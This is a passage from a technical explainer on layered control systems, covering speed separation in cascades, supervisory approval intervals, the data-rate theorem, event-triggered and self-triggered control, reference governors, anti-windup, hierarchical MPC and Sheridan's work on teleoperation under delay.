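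The lower bound of 5 does not always hold. When Vassnes replaced the tank with an upper process that settles by itself, the best separations ran from 2.9 to 8.1, and three of the seven were close to 3. Some of the high values also have little to do with the lower loop. Increasing the delay in the upper process from 1 to 3 minutes raised the best separation from 5.5 to 11 with the same lower loop, because the upper loop had to be slow to handle its own delay. The thesis does clearly show that the loops need more separation when the lower layer is less well known. In the basic case, allowing the lower layer's gain to fall to a tenth instead of a quarter raised the best separation from 5.5 to 8.1.

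### When the loops are too close

When the lower loop is too slow, the simplest remedy is to slow the upper loop, which only requires retuning it. In Control Global's *Cascade Control Perspective Tips*, the process control engineer Greg McMillan recommends this when the lower loop can't be made four times faster than the upper one. He would first try to speed up the lower loop with a faster sensor, a shorter controller cycle or a valve that sticks less.

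A slower upper loop takes longer to correct anything that only it can detect. *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (Dirza, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which several units, such as oil wells that share a supply of gas, each have a fast local controller. When total use exceeds the supply, a coordinator raises the price of the gas and each unit cuts its use. The coordinator must be at least 5 times slower than the slowest unit's controller. If two wells respond in 10 seconds and a third in 60, the coordinator needs a time constant of 300 seconds instead of 50. Total use can exceed the supply until the price has risen far enough, so Dirza and colleagues let a fast controller on selected units override the price whenever this happens.

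McMillan also suggests feeding the measured value of the lower loop back into the upper controller, a technique called external reset feedback. The upper controller's integral term then uses the flow the lower loop has delivered rather than the flow setpoint, so it stops raising the setpoint while the lower loop is still catching up.

Sensitivity-conditioning, the method of Picallo and colleagues, goes further and can remove the need for separation altogether. The lower layer gets an extra feedforward signal that tells it how fast its target is moving. If S is the change in the lower layer's settled value per unit change in x₁, the method adds S · dx₁/dt to dx₂/dt. In their linear example S is 1, since x₂ settles at the same value as x₁. With ε = 1, where the original system was unstable, the lower equation becomes

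dx₂/dt = ½x₁ − ½x₂ + (x₁ − 2x₂)

The poles are now −1 and −½, the same as those of the two layers analysed separately. The system is stable even though its lower layer is half as fast as its upper layer. Mehra, Parimi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Dynamics of Control*, derive a similar term geometrically. After rescaling, one of their examples is the same system at ε = ½. The extra term keeps that system from oscillating forever and makes both layers converge at the same rate.

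Picallo and colleagues also simulated a converter from direct to alternating current, with an upper loop for voltage and a lower loop for current. They kept the upper loop fixed, started the converter from zero and tried three speeds for the lower loop, with separations of about 1.7, 3.3 and 8.3 judged by the proportional gains alone. The ordinary cascade was unstable at the lowest speed, stable but with unacceptable overshoot at the middle speed, and acceptable at the highest. With sensitivity-conditioning, it worked at all three speeds, and a faster lower loop still reduced the overshoot.

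The method needs a model of the lower layer to calculate S, which an ordinary cascade doesn't need. Picallo and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, errors in S cause limited deviations rather than a collapse. The feedforward signal can also be larger than a motor or valve can deliver, and in that case they suggest combining it with a somewhat slower upper layer.

Another option is to design both loops in one calculation. Robust control methods search for the controller that keeps the worst-case error small over all frequencies, so in principle they could find the smallest speed separation that still works. Mallik tried this for a converter with an inner current loop and an outer voltage loop. Of the four designs he described, the two in which the lower loop was about 1,000 times faster than the upper one worked in simulation. The other two failed; in one the loops had about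 the same speed, and in the other the lower loop was about 100 times slower.

Mallik concluded that the ratio could only come down to around 1,000, a hundred times the conventional factor of ten. This result is hard to use because it comes from a handful of designs, none with a ratio between 1 and 1,000, and he says he doesn't fully understand how his design choices determined the ratio. Engineers routinely run such converters with a factor of ten, so his figure is surely not a physical limit. But the study doesn't support the hope that a joint design would permit less separation.

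Finally, engineers can merge the loops. McMillan would consider a single controller when the lower loop is too slow and brings no other benefit, such as correcting for an uneven valve. He would then set its derivative time equal to the time constant of the lower process, to compensate for the lag that the lower loop would have handled. Merging a plant's optimization and control layers is the same remedy on a larger scale.

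A well-known exception to the rule is the valve positioner, a small controller that moves the valve stem to the requested position. Almost every modern control valve has one. On a fast loop, such as liquid flow, the positioner may not be four times faster than the loop above it, so in the days of analog controllers engineers advised against using positioners on such loops. McMillan writes that this advice overlooked several factors, and engineers now recommend positioners on all control valves. The benefit of accurate valve positioning can outweigh some interaction between the loops.

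### The cost of stacking layers

If each layer must be f times slower than the one below it, the top layer of an n-layer hierarchy must be fⁿ⁻¹ times slower than the bottom one. For four layers, this is 5³ = 125 times slower at a factor of 5, and 10³ = 1,000 times slower at a factor of 10. If the lowest loop has a time constant of 1 second, the top loop has one of about 2 minutes in the first case and 17 minutes in the second.

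Deep cascades are more common than they look. McMillan describes a reactor in which the temperature controller gives a setpoint to a jacket temperature controller, which gives one to a flow controller, which gives one to the valve positioner. The positioner may contain another loop for air pressure, which would make five loops. The speed factor applies between each loop and the next, so it multiplies four times. Even at McMillan's minimum factor of 4, the reactor temperature loop must be 256 times slower than the innermost loop, and at a factor of 10 it must be 10,000 times slower.

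A large separation between layers "eats up" the available time window, as Skogestad puts it. The window runs from the fastest response the equipment can achieve to the slowest the process can tolerate. Suppose the fastest loop has a time constant of 1 second and the top layer needs one of 10 minutes or less, a ratio of 600. If each layer is 4 times slower than the one below it, five layers fit. Four fit at a factor of 5, and three at a factor of 10. Adding another layer requires a smaller separation between layers, faster equipment at the bottom or a slower response at the top.

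## How slowly the upper layer may act

The rule of 4 applies to an upper loop that adjusts its setpoint continuously. A real-time optimizer that runs every two hours, or an operator who looks at a screen every ten minutes, makes one decision and leaves it in place until the next. The approval interval, T, is the time between successive opportunities for the supervisor to change or stop what the lower layer does. How long T can be depends mostly on how errors develop during that interval.

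### Deciding and then waiting

Suppose the level in a storage tank is x centimetres away from its setpoint. Every T minutes an operator reads the level and changes the net inflow, which then stays constant until the next reading. The operator corrects in proportion to the error, so that the level moves back at k · x centimetres per minute, where k is the gain. Over one interval it moves by kT · x, which leaves an error of

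x_next = (1 − kT) · x

If kT is 1, one correction removes the whole error. If kT is between 1 and 2, each correction overshoots by less than the one before. Above 2, each overshoots by more. The loop is therefore stable only if kT is below 2.

For the same tank, with a gain of 0.1 per minute and an initial error of 10 cm, the outcome depends on how often the operator decides. With a decision every 10 minutes, the error is gone after one interval. At 15 minutes it goes to −5 cm, then 2.5 cm, and shrinks toward zero. At 20 minutes it alternates between 10 and −10 cm indefinitely. At 25 minutes it goes to −15 cm, then 22.5 cm, and keeps growing until the tank overflows or runs dry.

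Old data makes this worse. If each decision rests on a reading from one interval earlier, perhaps because a laboratory has to analyse a sample, the error follows

x_(n+1) = x_n − kT · x_(n−1)

Solutions of the form zⁿ require z² − z + kT = 0. When kT is above 1/4, the roots are a complex pair with product kT, so each has magnitude √(kT), and the error shrinks only if kT is below 1. If kT is exactly 1 and the operator decides every 10 minutes, the error cycles through 10, 0, −10, −10, 0 and 10 cm every hour, because the operator keeps correcting errors that the previous decision has already removed. The limit on kT falls to about 0.62 with data two intervals old and about 0.45 with data three intervals old.

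A supervisor with late data must therefore correct more gently. To avoid overshoot, kT can be at most 1 with fresh data but only 1/4 with data one interval old. At T = 10 minutes, the maximum gain falls from 0.1 to 0.025 per minute, and the 10 cm error takes an hour instead of ten minutes to fall below 1 cm.

### The drift bound

A stable loop can still let the tank overflow between two decisions. If M is the margin between the setpoint and the limit, d the fastest drift and r the time the supervisor needs to notice and act, the longest safe interval is

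T_max = M/d − r

With a margin of 10 cm and a drift of up to 0.5 cm per minute, the level takes at least 20 minutes to reach the limit. An operator who takes 5 minutes to notice and act must therefore check at least every 15 minutes. If the level gauge can be wrong by 1 cm, the margin shrinks to 9 cm and the interval to 13 minutes. If the gauge is accurate but the drift can be twice as fast, the interval falls to 5 minutes. At the original drift rate, an operator who needs more than 20 minutes to respond can't be sure of keeping the level within the limit, however often they check.

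The bound assumes that every correction returns the level to its setpoint, which an operator limited to a few fixed corrections can't do. The steering-error formula of Nakahira and colleagues also applies to the tank, because errors add up the same way in their model of the mountain biker. If each decision carries R bits, the operator has 2^R options. An operator who acts at the end of each interval has a delay of one interval, so the worst error is 1 + 1/(2^R − 1) times the largest drift per interval. Setting this error equal to the 10 cm margin, and ignoring reaction time, gives a longest interval of 20 · (1 − 2^(−R)) minutes. With two options (raise the level or lower it), that is 10 minutes, so the operator must act twice as often as one who can set any value. With four options it is 15 minutes, and with eight it is 17.5.

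### Errors that grow by themselves

Some errors grow faster as they get larger. A chemical reactor that runs too hot, for example, may react faster and get hotter still. If an error doubles every D minutes, it takes D · log₂(M/e) minutes to grow from a size e to the margin M. With D = 10, an unnoticed error of 0.1 reaches a margin of 10 after 66 minutes. A gauge ten times more precise would add only 33 minutes.

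The data-rate theorem also sets a minimum rate at which feedback must carry information to control such errors. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the theorem's usual form, for a linear system without noise and a channel without errors. It credits more general versions to Tatikonda and Mitter and versions for noisy systems to Nair and Evans, among others. In the simplest case, an error that doubles every D seconds needs more than 1/D bits of feedback per second.

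Suppose the lower layer can't measure the error and knows only that it lies within some range. Over one interval, that range grows by a factor a = 2^(T/D). A yes-or-no answer from the supervisor can at best halve it, so if a is 2 or more, the range never shrinks, whatever question the two layers have chosen. With R bits per answer, the condition for shrinking the range is a < 2^R, as Matni and colleagues state it.

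A supervisor that gives one yes-or-no answer every ten minutes can therefore keep an error bounded only if the error takes more than ten minutes to double. When several errors grow independently, the information rates they require add up. If one doubles every 20 minutes and another every 30, the supervisor must supply more than 1/20 + 1/30 = 1/12 of a bit per minute, so its yes-or-no answers must come less than 12 minutes apart.

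Meeting this condition is not enough for good control. Matni and colleagues also give the smallest worst-case error that any controller can guarantee:

1 + a + … + a^(m−1) + a^m/(2^R − a)

Here m is the number of intervals between a disturbance and its correction. The table applies this formula to one yes-or-no answer every ten minutes. The errors are in units of the largest disturbance that can enter during one interval.

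| Time for the error to double | Worst error if the supervisor corrects at the next check (m = 1) | Worst error if the correction comes one interval later (m = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| It does not grow | 2 | 3 |
| 40 minutes | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 20 minutes | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| 11 minutes | 16 | 32 |
| 10 minutes or less | unlimited | unlimited |

The theorem assumes that both sides know exactly how fast the error grows, that every answer arrives intact, that they share the best possible code, and that corrections can be as large as necessary. Real supervision usually falls short on all four. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* deals with unreliable links, and *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) deals with systems that grow unpredictably. A yes-or-no answer carries a full bit only if both answers are equally likely. A supervisor who says yes 99%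 of the time conveys about 0.08 bits per answer on average. At one answer every ten minutes, that is enough only for errors that take more than two hours to double. The calculation can also understate what a supervisor conveys, because it assumes that answers come at fixed times. A supervisor who can choose when to answer can convey some information by the timing alone.

The theorem is easier to satisfy when each of the supervisor's answers carries more bits. By sending 11 bits every ten minutes, the supervisor can in principle contain even an error that doubles every minute. But a small deviation that appears just after one answer grows about 1,000-fold before the next, so in practice it will often have crossed a limit by then.

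A single stop command can end a runaway, but it only starts the shutdown. The equipment then brings the process to rest using its own measurements, or the process settles by itself once the power is off. The command also has to arrive before the error is too large for the shutdown to handle.

Anything that grows too fast for the supervisor to contain must therefore be stabilized by a layer below it. Trimpe and D'Andrea, in *A Limiting Property of the Matrix Exponential with Application to Multi-loop Control* (2009), describe a pendulum that balances upright on a pivot. In their model, its lean doubles about every 0.2 seconds, so stabilizing it requires at least 5 bits of feedback per second. Their outer loop sends a velocity command 100 times a second, or about 20 times per doubling, to a motor controller that runs 1,000 times a second. A person who makes one decision every ten minutes could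 choose whether the pendulum should keep balancing, but would be too slow to balance it.

### Calling the upper layer only when necessary

A fixed interval based on the drift bound is short enough for the worst drift, so many of the supervisor's checks turn out to be unnecessary. In event-triggered control, the upper layer's last decision stands until some condition is met and the lower layer calls the upper layer again. According to the 2017 survey *Wireless Network Design for Control Systems*, a traditional condition is that the state has moved more than a threshold δ from its value at the last decision.

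Åström and Bernhardsson (2002), in *Comparison of Riemann and Lebesque sampling for first order stochastic systems*, showed that intervening only when a variable reaches a threshold gives better control than periodic sampling for some simple systems. For example, if a variable wanders at random with a variance that grows by 1 per minute, and each intervention resets it to zero, then intervening every T minutes gives an average squared error of T/2. If the upper layer instead intervenes only when the variable reaches ±√T, the average time between interventions is still T minutes, but the average squared error falls to T/6. The upper layer can therefore have a third of the squared error with the same number of interventions, or the same error with a third as many.

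Event-triggering reduces the tank operator's workload more when the worst drift is rare. With a margin of 10 cm, a worst drift of 0.5 cm per minute and an operator who needs 5 minutes to respond, the alarm must go off at 7.5 cm. At the worst drift, the operator gets a call every 15 minutes, as often as with fixed checks. If the drift is usually 0.05 cm per minute, the calls come about 150 minutes apart. The operator must still be able to respond within 5 minutes at any moment, so event-triggering reduces the number of decisions but doesn't give the operator more time for each one.

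A supervisor that acts only when called depends on continuous monitoring. *Exploiting isochrony in self-triggered control* (2010) points out that checking the condition for a call continuously requires dedicated hardware. The supervisor also isn't alerted to problems that the condition leaves out. The absence of a call can mean either that all is well or that the monitor has failed. The wireless survey notes that a lost or late message may matter more when there are fewer messages. A sensible precaution is to set a maximum interval after which the supervisor checks even without a call. Calls from several systems can also arrive together and form a queue.

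Self-triggered control needs no continuous monitor. At each decision, the upper layer uses a model to calculate when it must check the process again. In the tank, an operator who finds the level at its setpoint can return in 15 minutes. If the level is 4 cm too high and the operator leaves the inflow alone, 6 cm of margin remain, and the next check is due in 12 − 5 = 7 minutes. If the level is 7 cm too high, the next check is due in 1 minute.

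A self-triggered upper layer knows the time of its next decision in advance, as it does with a fixed interval, and can plan other work around it. *Lyapunov Event-triggered Stabilization with a Known Convergence Rate* (2018) calls this a strong advantage over event-triggering, which may need the communication channel at any time. However, the calculated interval has to be conservative, so the layer makes more decisions than it would with event-triggering. How many more depends on the model. In the two examples in *Exploiting isochrony in self-triggered control*, the calculated times hardly differed from those of an event-triggered controller. A self-triggered supervisor also doesn't monitor the level between checks, so if the level drifts faster than the model allows, the supervisor can't detect this until the next check.

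In *Periodic event-triggered control*, Heemels, Postoyan and colleagues (2015) combine the two ideas by checking the condition at fixed times and acting only if it is met. The monitor then needn't run continuously, but the time between checks adds to the reaction time. *Robust Self-Triggered Control Approaches Optimizing Sensors Utilization with Asynchronous Measurements* (2025) applies self-triggering to sensors that report at different times, to use them economically.

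### Slow and accurate above, fast and crude below

All these limits concern errors that the supervisor learns about only after they have begun. An upper layer that gets advance warning, as a mountain biker does by seeing the trail ahead, can be slow without adding to the error. For a rider with reflexes for the bumps and a planning layer for the trail, Nakahira and colleagues show that the smallest worst-case error is the sum of the two layers' errors. In one of their settings, each nerve carries 0.1 bits for every time step of its delay, bumps and bends are equally large, and the rider sees 100 steps ahead. If both layers must use the same kind of nerve, the best compromise is a delay of about 5 steps, and the total error is 9.8. If each layer can have its own kind, the reflexes do best with a delay of about 4 steps and the planning layer can use all 100, which reduces the total error to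 7.1. Most of the remaining error comes from the bumps, and a better planner can't reduce that part.

In a second experiment with their simulated ride, Nakahira and colleagues tested how delayed and coarser steering affected four people's errors. They added delays of up to 0.4 seconds to the steering, restricted it to between 1 and 7 bits, or did both at once. After allowing for the errors that people make anyway, the error with both changes was roughly the sum of the errors with each one alone. This result fits the formula, although it comes from only four people.

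The eyes show the same division of labour. A hand waved in front of a still head looks blurred at one or two waves per second, but if the hand is still and the head shakes, the blur starts only above about 20 shakes per second. A reflex from the inner ear compensates for head movements within about 10 milliseconds, over a nerve with some 20,000 fairly thick fibres. Tracking the hand depends on vision, which takes about ten times as long and uses the optic nerve, with about a million thin fibres. *Internal Feedback in Biological Control* describes the immune system in similar terms, and Matni and colleagues note that its slower, more specific response takes several days longer to develop than the general one.

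Matni and colleagues also give a condition under which a robot can safely follow a plan that its upper layer made with a simplified model. They assume that the planned velocity never reduces the distance to an obstacle faster than α times that distance per second, and that the lower layer's velocity error decays at a rate λ. The robot stays clear of the obstacle if λ is greater than α and the initial distance is at least the initial velocity error divided by λ − α (in the simplest case). With an initial error of 0.5 m/s and α = 1 per second, the robot needs 12.5 cm of initial clearance if λ is 5 per second, and 1 m if λ is 1.5 per second.

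In another reported test, a four-legged robot had to walk on stepping stones. When both the planner and the fast controller enforced the rule about where the feet could go, the robot missed no stones in 140 steps. It missed 5 times when only the fast controller enforced the rule, and 6 times when only the planner did. This is one experiment with small counts, but it suggests that a slow layer's limits work better when the fast layer enforces them too.

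Practice can also move a task from the slow layer to the fast one. In an example from Nakahira and colleagues, beginners throwing a ball think about when to let go, whereas skilled throwers time the release through the force and stiffness of their fingers, which adjust within milliseconds.

Adding the errors of the two layers is valid only if the layers don't disturb each other. In the experiment, the subjects sat in a chair and the bumps shook only the steering wheel. On a real trail, bumps also shake the rider's head, and a rider whose reflexes don't steady the eyes sees the trail less clearly and plans a worse path.

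## What the layers pass to each other

An upper layer that acts rarely must give commands that stay useful until its next decision. If somebody opens a window, a command to keep the room at 20°C still works because the lower loop adjusts the heater power, but a command to run the heater at half power is out of date. How long the upper layer can wait between decisions therefore depends on the kind of command as well as on how fast errors grow.

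### Setpoints, trajectories, limits and prices

Suppose a program plans the heating of a house once a day and a faster controller carries out the plan. The simplest command the program can send is a setpoint, such as 20°C. The controller then decides only how much heat to supply, which is enough to handle a frost. If the setpoint is out of date, the controller still works but holds the wrong temperature, and might heat an empty house all weekend. Subgoals serve as setpoints in some learned controllers.

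A trajectory gives a setpoint for every moment, say 17°C until 5 a.m. and then a steady rise to 20°C at 7 a.m. Fixing the timing helps when several units affect one another. A stale trajectory can be worse than a stale setpoint because its later points are only suitable if the earlier ones went to plan. If the heating fails until 6:30 a.m., the setpoint is by then 19.25°C but the house is still at 17°C. The controller also needs a rule for what to do when the trajectory runs out.

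In *Real-time Economic Optimization for an Integrated Plant via a Dynamic Optimization Scheme*, Tosukhowong and Lee simulated a reactor, a storage tank and a separator linked by a large recycle stream. Two predictive controllers ran every 6 minutes, and an optimizer above them had to raise production by 20%. When the optimizer ran hourly with a slow dynamic model and the controllers received trajectories, the plant moved gradually. A steady-state optimizer that ran every 10 hours made more abrupt changes, and the product concentration briefly fell below its limit. This favours trajectories, although the optimizers also differed in their models and in how often they ran.

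A limit, such as "stay between 18°C and 22°C", lets the controller do anything within it. A lower layer's operating envelope is the set of limits that somebody has approved in advance, within which it may act without asking. The permissions and budgets that people give AI agents are limits of this kind. A limit can stay valid however bad the weather gets, but the lower layer can't detect when the limit itself should have changed, for instance because someone in the house has fallen ill. A limit also doesn't specify what to aim for within it, so the lower layer needs its own objective.

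A price supplies part of that objective, and the lower layer calculates its own setpoints from it. Suppose heat from gas costs $0.10 per kWh, and a heat pump delivers 3 kWh of heat per kWh of electricity. At an electricity price of $0.27 per kWh, heat from the pump costs $0.09, so the controller uses the pump. If electricity rises to $0.33 and the controller still has the old price, it keeps using the pump at $0.11, 10% more than gas. A weight in a cost function, such as the value of a degree of comfort in dollars, works the same way. Neither a price nor a weight enforces a limit, so Dirza and colleagues added a fast override to the gas price for their oil wells.

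Real systems mix these commands. Sokoler, Dinesen and Jørgensen (2016), in *A Hierarchical Algorithm for Integrated Scheduling and Control*, describe a power company with many generators. A slow layer decides which generators are on. A fast layer then directly minimizes the cost of running them as wind and solar output varies, without a cost-optimal setpoint from the slow layer. In simulations, this split cut computing time by several orders of magnitude without a significant increase in operating cost. The on/off decisions can become outdated. If the wind drops, the fast layer can raise the output of generators that are running but can't start another. Sokoler and colleagues therefore suggest solving the slow problem again when the forecast changes significantly.

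### Setpoints that seldom need changing

The upper layer can act less often if the lower layer controls variables whose best setpoints hardly depend on disturbances. Skogestad calls such variables self-optimizing. Some inputs keep the plant at its most profitable limits, or a safety margin (a "back-off") inside any limit that it must not cross even briefly. The remaining inputs can then control the self-optimizing variables.

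Skogestad's example is a marathon runner who wants to finish in the shortest possible time. He suggests controlling heart rate rather than speed. Speed seems the obvious variable, but it is a bad choice because the optimum is at maximum speed. A setpoint above the speed the runner can sustain is infeasible, and any setpoint below it slows the runner down.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose the runner can sustain 4.0 m/s on a cool day and 3.7 m/s on a hot one, so the best times for the 42,195 metres are 175.8 and 190.1 minutes. A coach who must choose one speed for both days has to choose 3.7 m/s, and the runner loses 14.3 minutes on the cool day. Now suppose the best heart rate is 160 beats per minute on the cool day and 162 on the hot day, and that each beat below the best slows the runner by 0.02 m/s. If the coach sets a constant heart rate of 160, the runner loses no time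 on the cool day, but slows to 3.66 m/s on the hot day and loses 2.1 minutes.

The same calculation shows how much longer the upper layer can go between updates. Suppose a plant loses (u − d)² dollars an hour, where u is the input and d is a disturbance, so the best input is u = d. If the upper layer fixes u at 0 and d drifts to 5, the loss is $25 an hour. If the lower layer instead adjusts u to keep the measurement w = u − 0.8d at 0, u moves to 4 without a new command and the loss is $1 an hour. If the largest acceptable loss is $1 an hour, the upper layer has to update a fixed u each time d moves by 1, but can leave the setpoint for w unchanged until d has moved by 5.

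The slope of the cost, dJ/du, would be the ideal variable to control, but plants can rarely measure it. Skogestad adds that the input should have a large effect on the measurement used in its place. In the example, a measurement of 0.1 · (u − d) is proportional to the slope, so its best setpoint is 0 for every d. But if the instrument can be wrong by 0.2, u can be wrong by 2, which loses $4. With the same instrument error, controlling w loses at most $1.44 at d = 5, so w is the better choice.

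### Reference governors

A setpoint can be a good final target but unsafe to request in one step, because the lower loop may overshoot. A reference governor is an algorithm between the layers that adjusts the setpoint before the lower loop receives it. *Explicit Reference Governor for Continuous Time Nonlinear Systems Subject to Convex Constraints* (2014) defines the task as keeping the applied setpoint as close as possible to the requested one without breaking a constraint. The paper assumes the lower loop is already stable and settles whenever the setpoint is held constant.

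At each time step, the governor receives the requested setpoint r and takes the current state of the loop. It picks a candidate setpoint between the last one it applied and r. Then, as *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (2026) describes, it predicts how the loop would respond if the candidate stayed constant over the prediction horizon, and checks the response against every limit. It applies the candidate closest to r that passes. In *Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications* (2024), the rule is

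v_n = v_(n−1) + κ · (r_n − v_(n−1))

where v_n is the setpoint that the governor applies at step n and κ is the largest number between 0 and 1 that keeps the predicted response within the limits. At κ = 1 the request goes through unchanged, and at κ = 0 the old setpoint stays.

For example, suppose a tank has been steady at 50 cm and its level loop overshoots by 16.3%. An optimizer requests 100 cm, but the level must not exceed 105 cm. Passing on the request would make the level peak at about 108 cm. The governor calculates that a step of 47.3 cm would peak at exactly 105 cm, so κ is 0.946 and it applies a setpoint of 97.3 cm. It holds the setpoint there while the level rises, because any further increase would push the peak over the limit. Once the level has peaked and started to fall, the governor can apply the full 100 cm.

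The governor can always fall back on the old setpoint, because it chose that setpoint to be safe if held constant. *Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications* uses this to prove that a system that starts in a safe state always stays within its limits. According to *Modeling and Constraint-Aware Control of Pressure Dynamics in Water Electrolysis Systems* (2025), the applied setpoint guarantees safety for all future time if it stays constant. An old setpoint may become unprofitable, but it remains safe even if the governor stops working, as long as the model holds and disturbances stay within the range it allows for.

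A system can stay within its limits on the way to a setpoint and still violate them once it settles there. *Optimization-Free Constrained Control with Guaranteed Recursive Feasibility* (2026) therefore handles the path and the final steady state separately, and requires both to respect the limits. If the optimizer in the example requested 110 cm, the governor could never pass on the full request, however slowly it moved the setpoint, and the optimizer would need some signal that this had happened.

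### What has to travel upward

An input saturates when it reaches the end of its range, as when a valve is fully open. The loop that uses it can no longer reach its setpoint. If the layer above receives no signal that the input has saturated, its integral term keeps adding up an error that the lower layer can't remove, which is called integral windup.

Consider a tank whose level controller sets the flow for a pump. All flows are in centimetres of level per minute, and the pump can deliver at most 5. With e as the distance of the level below its setpoint, the level controller requests a flow of

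q_s = 0.2 · e + I, where dI/dt = 0.01 · e

During heavy demand, the outflow is also 5, so the pump runs at full power while the level stays 10 cm too low. At first I is 3 and the request is 5, which the pump can deliver. But the error persists, so I grows by 0.1 every minute. After 30 minutes the controller requests a flow of 8, but the pump still delivers 5.

Then the outflow drops to 3 and the level rises by 2 cm per minute. The pump should start slowing immediately, but it runs at full power for almost 8 more minutes, until the request has fallen back to 5. By then the level is 5.8 cm above its setpoint, and it peaks at about 12 cm above. The level overshoots because the integral term has to lose what it gained, and it can only do that while the level is above the setpoint.

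The cure is to report the saturation to the level controller. If the controller stops changing I while the pump is at its limit, I stays at 3. When the outflow drops, the request falls below 5 at once, and the level overshoots by only about 1.4 cm. Skogestad recommends a smoother method called tracking, which adds the term (q − q_s)/T_t to dI/dt, where q is the flow the pump actually delivers and T_t is a time the engineer chooses. With T_t = 5 minutes, the request in the example levels off at 5.5 instead of climbing to 8. External reset feedback also uses the delivered flow to prevent windup. In a deep cascade, every layer has to pass the report up, since a saturated valve at the bottom can cause windup in any integral term above it.

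Anti-windup prevents the overshoot afterwards, but the level stays 10 cm too low while the demand lasts. Skogestad's rule is that an input that may saturate should control only a variable that the plant can leave uncontrolled when that happens. If the variable must stay controlled, another input has to take over.

An optimizer can also send down targets that are infeasible from the start. In Tosukhowong and Lee's plant, this can happen because each local controller leaves out the effects of the other units. They put a small calculation between the layers, which replaces the optimizer's inputs u_g with locally feasible inputs u_ls by minimizing

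Σ (u_ls − u_g)²

Unlike a reference governor, the optimizer checks the local limits only at the end of the controllers' prediction horizon, four hours ahead. The plant may therefore deviate from its plan, so the optimizer also needs feedback on what actually happened. Tosukhowong and Lee update its estimate of the plant's state every 6 minutes, although it computes new targets only once an hour.

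### Two-layer predictive control as a contract

The commands and reports can also work like a contract. The upper layer plans with a reduced model and stays a set distance inside the real limits, and the lower layer keeps its deviation from the plan smaller than that distance.

The case of a simulated robot in a maze, from Stamouli, Tsiamis and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems*, shows how to choose the distance. The planner uses MPC, runs once a second and assumes that it can set the robot's acceleration directly. The real robot can change its acceleration only at a limited rate, so it strays from the plan at every turn. If the robot starts at rest where the plan starts, the lower layer's tracking controller keeps it within

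ε = γ · ū_max

of the plan, where ū_max is the largest acceleration that the planner may use and γ depends on the tracking controller. A planner that uses gentler accelerations therefore gets a smaller error. To keep the robot out of the walls, the planner must keep its own path at least ε away from them.

The narrowest corridor is 0.75 units wide. If the tracking controller runs twice a second, ε is at most 0.23, which leaves the planner a strip at least 0.29 wide. If it runs once a second, the same rate as the planner, ε is 0.83, which leaves the planner no room, and the task becomes impossible.

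The tracking bound holds at every step of the fast controller. The robot is guaranteed to be outside the walls only at the planner's steps, once a second, because the planner checks its path only then. Stamouli and colleagues assume a linear model, exact state measurements and no disturbances. In the simulation, the robot stayed clear of the walls throughout, although at some turns it left the smaller area set for the planner's path, a deviation the margin is meant to allow.

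Farina, Zhang and Scattolini (2017), in *A hierarchical multirate MPC scheme for interconnected systems*, put predictive controllers in both layers. The upper one plans for the whole plant with a reduced model and holds its inputs constant over a long period. Faster local controllers add corrections, and the two layers split the range of each input. If a valve can move 10 units in either direction, the upper layer might use up to 8 and the local controller up to 2. During each long period, the local controllers steer the plant toward the state that the upper layer predicted for the end of the period. The upper layer treats any remaining gap as a disturbance of limited size, tightens its limits to allow for it and starts its next plan from the measured state.

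They prove that if the plant starts close enough to its target, both layers can always find a solution, the inputs stay within their limits and the plant converges to a region around the target. Under a further condition, it converges to the target itself. The proof requires a linear plant that settles without control, measured states, two models that agree at steady state, and a long enough upper period. A longer period reduces the mismatch between the models, so the local controllers need a smaller share of the inputs, but it also makes the upper layer less responsive. In the limit, the upper layer becomes a steady-state optimizer, much like RTO in a refinery.

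There may also be limits on how the upper layer can change its plan. *Stable Hierarchical Model Predictive Control Using an Inner Loop Reference Model* (2013) makes the inner loop match a shared reference model, at least approximately, but its stability proof also requires a limit on how much the planned trajectories vary from one instant to the next.

A larger permitted deviation gives a local controller more freedom to improve its own unit but lets it disturb neighbouring units more, as Raghuraman and Koeln (2022) point out in *Hierarchical MPC for coupled subsystems using adjustable tubes*. If a tank overflows at 100 cm and its controller may deviate from the plan by 5 cm, the upper layer can plan for at most 95 cm, and for less if a neighbouring tank can also raise the level. Raghuraman and Koeln let the upper layer choose the permitted deviations along with the plan and send both down,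 so it can allow large deviations when the units hardly affect one another and small ones when they need close coordination. For linear systems, they prove that the inputs and states stay within their limits, and they note that earlier multi-rate work did not show this explicitly for the states.

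## Sheridan's supervisory control of automated loops

When the upper layer is a person, the limits on delay and decision rate still apply, but nobody can retune the person. The theory of this arrangement grew out of the practical question, in the early space programme, of how someone on Earth could operate a mechanical arm on the Moon.

The difficulty is the signal delay. When Houston spoke with the Apollo astronauts, each reply came after almost three seconds, about ten times longer than human reaction times would explain, according to ASU News' *New virtual approach to science in space* (2017). Someone steering a robotic arm over the same link would see the result of each movement about three seconds after making it.

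### Moving and waiting

Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, asked people to grasp a small block with a remote arm under delays of up to 3.2 seconds. An operator who keeps steering by an old picture corrects errors that are already gone. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators avoided this without instruction. They made a movement without feedback, waited for the picture to catch up, and made the next one. In later simulations, people switched to this "move-and-wait" strategy at delays as short as a quarter of a second.

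The strategy makes the time for a task predictable from trials without delay. In simplified form,

t ≈ t₀ + N · (t_d + t_r)

where t₀ is the time the task takes without delay, N is the number of waits, t_d is the delay and t_r is the operator's reaction time. If a task takes 10 seconds without delay and needs eight waits, then with a delay of 3 seconds and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds it takes about 36 seconds.

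Ferrell's device could only move in two directions and grip. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the test with a device that could move and rotate like a human arm. To delay the picture by 3.5 seconds, he ran one video tape through two recorders, the first recording and the second playing back. Three subjects stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and placed a plate over a peg. They completed all three tasks by moving and waiting, and completion time again rose linearly with the number of waits. The delay mostly lengthened the final positioning, which needs the most precision.

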